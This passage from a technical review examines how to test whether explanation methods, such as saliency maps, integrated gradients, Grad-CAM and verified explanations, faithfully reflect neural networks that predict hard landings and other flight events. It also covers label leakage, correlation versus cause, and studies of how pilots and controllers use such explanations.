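After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. Each score includes the input's distance from the baseline, so large deviations stand out even when the gradients are meaningless. The flare is a large deviation in a landing, so a plot that shows only the size of the scores could highlight it even if the network has learned nothing about landings. This is a reason for flight analysts to keep the signs.

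Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. An airline could do the same with the labels "hard" and "normal" on its landings. If the new network's explanations still centred on the flare, that focus would not be evidence that the original network had learned how hard landings differ from normal ones.

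These tests are easy to pass. Randomising the final weights will almost always change a class activation map, whether or not an analyst would read the original map correctly. A failure can also be ambiguous. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects but only one determined the label.

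### Planting a known signal

Researchers can test an explanation against known evidence by adding a signal to artificial data, training a network to detect it and checking whether the explanation marks the signal's location. Deletion and randomisation tests do not show where the evidence was.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 such datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). Most of their recordings had 50 parameters and 50 time steps, with a constant added to certain cells for one class and subtracted for the other. They tested ten attribution methods, not including class activation maps, on recurrent networks, transformers and TCNs that classified more than 95% of recordings correctly.

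The methods were better at locating the right moments than the right parameters. When a time step scored highly, so did nearly every parameter in it, including those that contained only noise. This bias towards time was clear in TCNs, and the type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For the invented landing, the timing "eight to six seconds before touchdown" would therefore deserve more confidence than the parameter "control column".

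Ismail and colleagues improved the results with a two-step calculation. It first masks each time step and measures how much all the attributions change. It then masks single parameters within the time steps that mattered, and multiplies the two scores. This takes many more passes through the network.

They also found that, in most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy after deletion had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not mean that a method had found the signal. Impossible inputs cannot explain this, because the replacements came from the same distribution as the original data.

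Baer and colleagues examined the conflict more closely using single-parameter series of 150 steps. Each series contained a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random position, and the two classes differed only in the signal's strength or length. The researchers tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion on two convolutional networks.

The explanations matched the known positions of the signal better for the class with the stronger or longer signal in seven of eight datasets, but deletion tests gave better scores to the other class in six of the eight. In one case, occlusion located a strong wave much better than a weak one, scoring 0.68 and 0.31 on a scale where random guessing gives 0. Replacing time steps with zeros reversed the order, with 0.23 for the strong wave and 0.56 for the weak one. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two kinds of score ranged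 from −0.18 to 0.29, so one was almost no help in predicting the other.

As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, the known positions are not a perfect standard either. A network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone, and an explanation that marks only the edges is then faithful but scores badly for missing the middle. For flight data, their results support reporting test scores separately for hard and normal landings, since an average could hide that a method works for only one of them.

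Some newer benchmarks include class activation methods. *TimeSliver* (2026) reports an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.55 to 0.64 for Grad-CAM on four artificial datasets. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random ranking would score a value equal to the share of steps that contain the signal, so these figures do not mean that Grad-CAM was right 55 to 64% of the time. They also come from a paper that proposes a rival method. *ShapeX* (2025), which also proposes a rival method, reports that competing methods tend to mark outliers as key features.

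Flight recordings contain many conspicuous moments unrelated to a hard landing, such as a turn onto the final approach. One of the datasets in *AnchorMoE* (2026) imitates this. Each recording has two short patterns that determine the class and a stronger pattern that is unrelated to it. A good explanation must not highlight the stronger pattern.

An airline could build a similar test from normal landings. It would use a flight simulator to add a nose-down push, with the resulting changes in pitch and descent, to half of the landings and an unrelated roll to all of them. *xaitimesynth* (2026) presents software for generating artificial time series in which the positions of the added features are known, but the airline would need a separate model of the flight dynamics. The test would use a network trained on the edited flights, so a method that explains this network well may still fail on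 the airline's own, which learned from messier signals.

### Training the network again

Retraining a network with different starting weights can test its explanations, just as it can test a latent variable. Suppose ten networks of the same design predict hard landings equally well, and eight of their maps mark the push and two mark the flare. The airline can then report that most networks of this kind respond to the push, which is more useful than a claim about one network. Wei and colleagues note that gradient-based parameter rankings can shift with the starting weights and even during training.

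Explanations that are consistent across networks can still be unfaithful. If the networks rely on different members of a correlated pair of flight parameters, their explanations can differ and all be faithful.

Retraining also gets around the impossible flights, because the new networks have masked recordings in their training data. *AnchorMoE* trains a separate network on only the 20% of time steps that an explanation ranks highest, with the rest masked. If that network classifies well, those steps contain enough information for the task. *TimeSliver* uses four different network designs for this test and averages their accuracy.

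Training a new network on only the marked seconds measures what information those seconds contain, but the original network may have ignored them. Suppose it used the heading while the explanation marked the flare. A new network that sees only the flare would probably predict hard landings quite well, so the unfaithful explanation would pass the test.

Software exists for several of these tests, but the packages measure different things. According to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), the Quantus package offers "faithfulness correlation" and several measures of stability under small input changes, while time_interpret offers "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency". A claim that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test and the replacement values.

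### What flight studies have offered as evidence

IMTCN's abstract offers case studies as evidence of interpretability, and Bay and Bisot judged their engine maps by whether they made physical sense. Such evidence shows only that an explanation is believable.

In their study of Cessna faults, Wei and colleagues compared four attribution methods and also added two levels of random noise to the most confidently classified flight for each fault. For a leaking intake gasket, the network's confidence fell from 0.854 to 0.626 and then to 0.339, while the attributions spread from a few distinct periods to the whole flight. The researchers concluded that the attributions had captured what the network relied on, because they spread out as the noise destroyed it.

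The conclusion is too strong because noise changes the recording as well as the network's answer. An edge detector's output would also blur, although it has no connection to the network. To separate the two effects, one could randomise the network's weights while keeping the flight the same, or add noise only to the highlighted periods and compare the result with equal noise elsewhere. The gasket leak is also one of the two faults for which the four methods' lists of leading sensors had nothing in common, so explanations can evidently behave as expected under noise and still disagree about which sensor mattered.

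An airline that already has a trained network could add a useful test with little extra computation. Deleting three-second windows from 1,000 landings takes 58,000 passes through the network, plus one per landing for the original prediction. Wei and colleagues' network, LiteInception, takes 6.35 milliseconds per pass on an ordinary processor, so a network of similar speed would finish in just over six minutes.

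### Explanations with a mathematical guarantee

Deletion tests a limited number of replacements, and an untested one might give a different result. VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) removes this uncertainty for small changes by using a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input within a given range.

VeriX goes through an image one pixel at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. For each pixel, the verifier checks whether changing it and the pixels already judged irrelevant, each by at most ε, could move the output by more than a permitted amount, δ. If not, VeriX adds the pixel to the irrelevant ones. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the verifier supplies an altered image that moves the output by more than δ.

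The remaining pixels form the explanation. If they keep their values, changing the other pixels by up to ε cannot move the output by more than δ. Methods without such proofs can fail badly. Anchors, an earlier method, selects image segments that should be almost sufficient for the prediction. Wu and colleagues took 100 of its traffic-sign explanations, kept the selected segments and overlaid the rest with parts of other images. They made 1,000 such changes per explanation, and the prediction stayed the same throughout for only 15 of the 100.

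VeriX was also applied to a network that estimated a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, using grey images of 27 by 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, the explanations included the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. In some images they also included empty ground at the bottom, because the network used the absence of a line there.

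Computing one explanation with ε at 3% took an average of 115 seconds for a small fully connected network, 387 seconds for a larger one and 8,815 seconds, almost two and a half hours, for a convolutional network. These images have 1,458 pixels, while the approach recordings of Bleu Laine and colleagues have 4,698 cells. If each cell took as long as a pixel did with the convolutional network, explaining one landing would take about eight hours. That might be acceptable in an accident investigation, but it is too slow for a fleet's daily flights.

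The guarantee also covers only changes of up to ε. For example, it might cover a change of 75 feet a minute in the rate of descent but not the removal of the push. A smaller ε makes more cells irrelevant. In one test with a handwritten digit, every pixel was irrelevant when ε was 1%, which left no explanation. Going through the pixels in a different order can also produce a different explanation with the same guarantee.

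In a flight recording, the verifier would change each cell independently, so it could change height without changing vertical speed. Some cells would then be included in the explanation only because they rule out impossible flights. To prevent this, engineers would have to add the relations between parameters as constraints, which might make the proofs take longer. VeriX also explains wrong predictions as readily as correct ones.

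### When the explanation rediscovers the rule

A completely faithful explanation can still be useless if the model's input contains the answer or something very close to it, a problem called label leakage. For example, if the network receives the acceleration that defines a hard landing, an attribution would peak at touchdown and could pass every test above, but the airline would learn nothing that its exceedance software had not already reported.

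Removing the acceleration column is not enough if the touchdown rows remain. The invented aircraft is descending at 540 feet a minute, or 9 feet a second, when its wheels touch. If the landing gear stops this descent in about a third of a second, the average acceleration is about 1.8 g. A network can learn this relation from vertical speed, and its explanation would then restate the definition in terms of another parameter.

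Ending the input before touchdown helps, but how much depends on how quickly the event develops. With IMTCN's shorter lead time of two seconds, the input still shows the invented aircraft descending at 850 feet a minute only 24 feet above the runway. With the longer lead time of four seconds, the input no longer includes the descent rate just before touchdown. The prediction then has to rely on signs of trouble earlier in the approach, and an explanation can point to something a pilot might have corrected.

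The benefit is smaller for an event that changes slowly, such as excessive approach speed. An aircraft that is 15 knots too fast ten seconds before the check will usually still be too fast at the check. The network can use the last recorded speed as its prediction, and the explanation would show that the aircraft was already too fast.

The way developers cut the recordings can also leak information. Suppose every input ends exactly four seconds before touchdown. The invented aircraft is then at 54 feet, so it must descend at an average of 810 feet a minute until it lands. An aircraft with a better flare, averaging 480 feet a minute, would be at 32 feet. A model could therefore infer from the last height how well the pilot is about to flare, although the flare is not in the input and nobody in the cockpit knows the exact time of touchdown in advance. Ending every input at a fixed height, as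 Bleu Laine and colleagues do, prevents this leak.

Developers can gauge how much leakage may remain by testing a basic rule that uses only the last row of the input, such as "vertical speed above a limit means a hard landing", and comparing its precision and recall with the network's. If the network does no better, a detailed map of its reasoning adds little. If it does much better, the analyst should look for explanations in the flights that the network classified correctly and the rule did not.

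Leakage can also come from how developers divide the data. Wei and colleagues labelled flights before a repair as faulty and those after it as normal, then split the flights into training and test sets with the same mix of faults. This does not ensure that all flights of one aeroplane are in the same set. The main battery's current scored highly for all 19 faults, from cracked cylinders to leaking rocker covers, which the researchers attribute to the current reflecting engine load. But if flights before the same repair appeared in both sets, the current might also help the network identify a particular aeroplane and predict the fault it had in the training data. Testing on aeroplanes absent from training would distinguish these two explanations.

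### From attribution to cause

Even without leakage, a faithful explanation of a correct prediction describes what was useful for predicting, which need not be a cause. For example, pilots often push the nose down because the aircraft is too high. If being too high makes hard landings more common and the push itself has no effect, a model could still use the push to predict hard landings, and a faithful explanation would then include it.

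| Approach | Landings with a push | Hard | Landings without a push | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 800 | 32 (4%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| On the glide path | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) |
| All | 1,800 | 37 (2.1%) | 9,200 | 53 (0.6%) |

Across all landings, a hard landing is about 3.6 times as common after a push as without one. The push is therefore a valid predictor for a network whose input does not show the glide path, and a faithful explanation would highlight it. But teaching pilots not to push would prevent none of the hard landings in this example, although teaching them to reach the glide path earlier might prevent some.

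Deleting the push from the recording cannot reveal the mistake, because it changes only the network's input. The network would lower its probability of "hard", as expected if the explanation is faithful, even though the real aircraft would have landed just as hard.

The airline can look for the effect by comparing recorded landings with and without a push at the same height above the glide path, as the rows of the table do. The data must then include every important condition that affects both the push and the touchdown, and a gust near the ground may not appear clearly in any parameter. A flight simulator can repeat the same approach in the same wind with and without the push, including the pilot's response afterwards. If the touchdown is equally hard both times, the instructor should look for another cause, even if the explanation passed every faithfulness test.

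## How analysts, pilots and controllers use explanations

A safety analyst can spend hours reviewing a finished flight. The analyst needs to know which seconds and parameters to look at, and can check the answer against the recorded curves. A crew on approach has seconds to correct the flight path or abandon the landing. Air traffic controllers are also short of time, and they handle several aircraft at once. They remain responsible for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart, known as separation, even when software proposes how to do it, so they have to judge a proposal before issuing it as an order.

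### A warning that names no parameter

In *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a cockpit assistant for the European project SafeTeam. Its classifier, trained on A320 recordings, predicts four nautical miles before the runway whether the approach will be unstable. When it predicts an unstable approach, the word "STABILIZE" appears in yellow on the main flight display. The message does not name the parameter at fault, so the pilots received no explanation for the alert.

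Five pilots from three airlines flew approaches to Munich in a research simulator, some with the assistant on and some with it off. Of the 24 approaches in the results, eight were unstable, seven because of excess speed. The classifier flagged only two approaches, one of which was stable. Its precision was 50% and its recall 12.5%, compared with 85% and 53% when its developers first tested it on airline data. Part of the drop may be because the simulator modelled a Dornier 728, which is lighter than an A320 and flies its approaches more slowly.

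Four of the pilots rated their awareness of the situation at an average of 9.56 out of 11 with the assistant on and 8.19 with it off, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Explanations cannot have caused this difference. The alert can account for little of it, because it appeared on at most two of the twelve approaches rated with the assistant on. The pilots may have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that all was well, which would have been false reassurance because the classifier missed seven of the eight unstable approaches. Workload ratings were slightly higher with the assistant on, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

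Under the rules of the trial, all eight unstable approaches required a go-around, but the pilots flew only one. The assistant had flagged that approach, and the pilot reported already forming the decision when the message helped to confirm it. Beller and colleagues say the trial supports the assistant's potential to improve compliance with the go-around rule, but they acknowledge that there were too few cases for a quantitative analysis. One go-around is very weak evidence, and any effect would be attributable to the alert.

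### What the pilots wanted to know

In interviews after the flights, pilots asked for alerts that name the parameter at fault. One said that when an alert says only "stabilize", finding the problem takes about three seconds. That delay matters because an aircraft four miles out on a standard three-degree path at 145 knots reaches the 1,000-foot stability check about 25 seconds later. The same pilot worried about false alerts at busy moments, because a crew looking for a nonexistent fault could let another parameter drift out of limits. Other pilots feared that more detail would clutter the display, and Beller and colleagues suggest letting each pilot choose whether to see it.

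Another pilot wanted the warning at six miles, which would leave about 75 seconds before the check. The classifier would then have to predict from less of the approach.

The classifier logged the five inputs that most influenced each prediction, but the display did not show them. In Beller and colleagues' sample record, the air-pressure setting from the weather report ranks first, airspeed at four miles second and the date fifth. A crew can act on the airspeed but not on the air pressure or the date. A cockpit display would probably have to leave out inputs the crew can't act on, which would make its explanation easier to use but less complete. Designers could keep the full list for the review after landing.

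For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot but did not test any display. The pilots wanted to know why a system gave advice that differed from their own view, but they worried more about automation that helps on routine flights and adds work when plans change.

One of them also said that when he reads the instruments, he checks that the hydraulic pressure is in the green range and does not care whether it is 260 or 280 bar. An alert that marks the one parameter outside its normal range would suit this habit better than a ranked list of attribution scores.

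### Controllers preferred the answer alone

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) compared three displays of the same advice. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. The algorithm proposed turns for aircraft on conflicting paths. The first display showed only the proposed paths and the orders to give. The second added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, sometimes with an alternative, and what the controller would have to do after a delay.

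Nine controllers and other air traffic experts, each with more than ten years' experience, used the displays in a simulation in Toulouse. The table gives their average agreement with several statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
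| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| It improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The explanations did not improve participants' own sense of why the algorithm had chosen a solution, and they made the solution harder to understand. Hurter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more explanation increases trust and awareness. The differences in ratings are tiny. Confidence was 3.22 with the heat map and 2.89 without it, a total difference of three points across nine people, and the paper reports no significance test. The experiment also did not compare good advice with deliberately bad advice, so the ratings cannot show whether the extra confidence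 was justified.

Eight of the nine preferred the solution alone, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said a controller has one second to understand a proposal. Several found the coloured areas confusing and objected to the red because on their screens it means a controller must act immediately. They thought explanations would be more useful in training and debriefing, where controllers could learn when to trust the tool. Two warned that trainees introduced to the tool too early might copy its methods before developing their own.

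The controllers' responsibility for separation also affected their answers. Some expected that controllers who trusted the tool would stop checking its proposals and gradually lose their skills. One was reluctant to accept any solution but his own, because he might not recover quickly if another solution failed. It might help him more to know how long an order could wait, or what to do if an aircraft turned late, than to know why the algorithm had chosen a left turn. The heat map and the storyboard both contained some of this information, but they took too long to read.

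These results apply only loosely to class activation maps, because the heat map in Toulouse showed which paths were safe.

### Matching detail to reading time

Showing a short explanation first and more on request serves people with different amounts of time. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, took this approach for the control tower at Alicante, with EASA's operational explainability in mind. Their assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. The last column of the table gives an invented equivalent for an analyst reviewing hard landings.

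| Reading time | Display at Alicante | Possible display for a safety analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Overview of expected traffic | Number of flights flagged this week |
| Under 10 seconds | Proposed change of order, with a short reason | "Check the descent below 100 feet" |
| Under 1 minute | Data behind the change | Difference map, parameter scores and recorded curves |
| 1 to 5 minutes, after the shift | Log of all changes, for debriefing | Nearest past flights and what investigators found |

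Controllers move the pointer over an aircraft's place in the order to see the short reason, and click to see the data. In busy periods most would probably read only the short reason, so it has to be accurate on its own. At Alicante it reads "Expected time to use the runway" followed by a time, with a note if two aircraft have swapped places. This is quick to read, but it gives only the result of the calculation and not the cause of the change, such as an arriving aircraft that slowed down.

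Venditti and colleagues removed unnecessary levels after controllers tried simple prototypes in early sessions. They do not report whether the explanations led to better or faster decisions, so the reading times are design targets.

### When a convincing map supports a wrong answer

Explanations can encourage over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when one should have rejected it. Suppose the class activation map for a false alarm peaks when the pilot pushes the control column. An analyst who finds the push in the recording may feel that they have checked the prediction, although they have confirmed only that the push happened. A list of past flights that are similar for an irrelevant reason can mislead in the same way.

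Relying on an explanation is most dangerous when no single measurement can answer the analyst's question. The recorded acceleration shows whether a landing was hard, but an analyst who has to decide whether an unusual flight was unsafe has no such measurement and may rely heavily on the explanation.

No experiment published by October 2026 appears to have tested class activation maps or latent-space views of flight recordings with safety analysts. The trials with pilots and controllers cannot fill this gap, because the SafeTeam trial produced one false alert and no explanations, and the Toulouse experiment measured confidence but did not test how people responded to bad advice.

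A suitable experiment would give analysts a mixture of correct and false alarms, show the map to only some of them, and record which alarms they accept. The results for 100 alarms might look like this:

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| False alarms accepted (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 86 | 84 |

In this invented example, analysts with the map agree with the network more often and would probably report more trust in it, but they also make more mistakes. The map would look successful on a trust questionnaire, so the experiment has to report decisions on correct alarms and false alarms separately.

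A third group of analysts could receive maps from a network with random weights. If they accepted as many false alarms as the group with real maps, seeing any map would be enough to persuade people. The experiment should also measure review time, because a map that halves it may be useful even if accuracy doesn't change.

### Models that people can read directly

Developers can avoid a separate explanation by using a model whose rules people can read. The rules describe exactly what the model computes, so no one needs to check whether they are faithful to it. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate.

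*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares two rule-based classifiers with a neural network at choosing which of three airports a diverting A320 should land at. Seven factors described each airport, including its distance, the crosswind, the spare runway length and the fuel remaining on arrival, so each decision had 21 inputs.

In the simpler classifier, a rule applies when every input x_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i:

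l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every i

These limits form a box in the space of inputs, called a hyperrectangle. A pilot could read such a rule as "if airport B has at least 600 metres of spare runway and a crosswind below 15 knots, choose B", with further limits for the other inputs. The second classifier replaces the box with a hyperellipsoid, a stretched and tilted ball with centre μ and a shape given by the matrix A:

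(x − μ)ᵀ A⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ 1

The tilt lets one rule express a trade-off, such as accepting more crosswind when the runway is longer.

| Model | Accuracy | How readable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperellipsoid rules | 86.34% | Explicit rules, but hard to interpret |
| Neural network | 82.20% | No readable rules |
| Hyperrectangle rules | 78.33% | Explicit limits for each input |

Quintero Guzman and colleagues favour the hyperellipsoid rules as the best balance of accuracy and transparency, but also describe them as difficult to interpret. With 21 inputs, a box needs 42 limits, while an ellipsoid needs 21 numbers for its centre and up to 231 for its shape. A pilot could not read that in an emergency, and even an engineer with more time would struggle. The most readable rules were the least accurate, so there is still a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

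Accuracy figures such as 86.34% also measure how well the model reproduces a formula's answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it predicts pilots' decisions. The original data came from a survey in which 46 participants ranked the airports in 12 scenarios. To get enough training data, the researchers combined airports into 7,140 new scenarios, which no pilot judged. They matched each new scenario to the most similar original one and used a formula to calculate which airport pilots would prefer, giving more weight to closer matches.

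The test may also have been easy. Twelve scenarios with three airports each contain 36 airports, and there are exactly 7,140 ways to choose three from 36. This suggests the new scenarios reuse the same airports in every possible combination. A random split would then put the same airports in both the training and the test data, so the result would be weak evidence of how the model performs at an airport it has never seen. Quintero Guzman and colleagues leave tests with real flight data and with pilots using the system to future work.

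Readable rules would be harder to apply to flight recordings. Each approach in Bleu Laine and colleagues' data has 4,698 cells, so a rule that set a lower and an upper limit for every cell would need 9,396 limits. Developers would first have to reduce each landing to a few quantities that instructors already use, such as the height at which the flare began and the rate of descent at 50 feet. They could then train a rule-based model and a neural network on the same landings and compare how many hard landings each one misses. If the difference is small, the airline could use the rules without needing a map to explain them.
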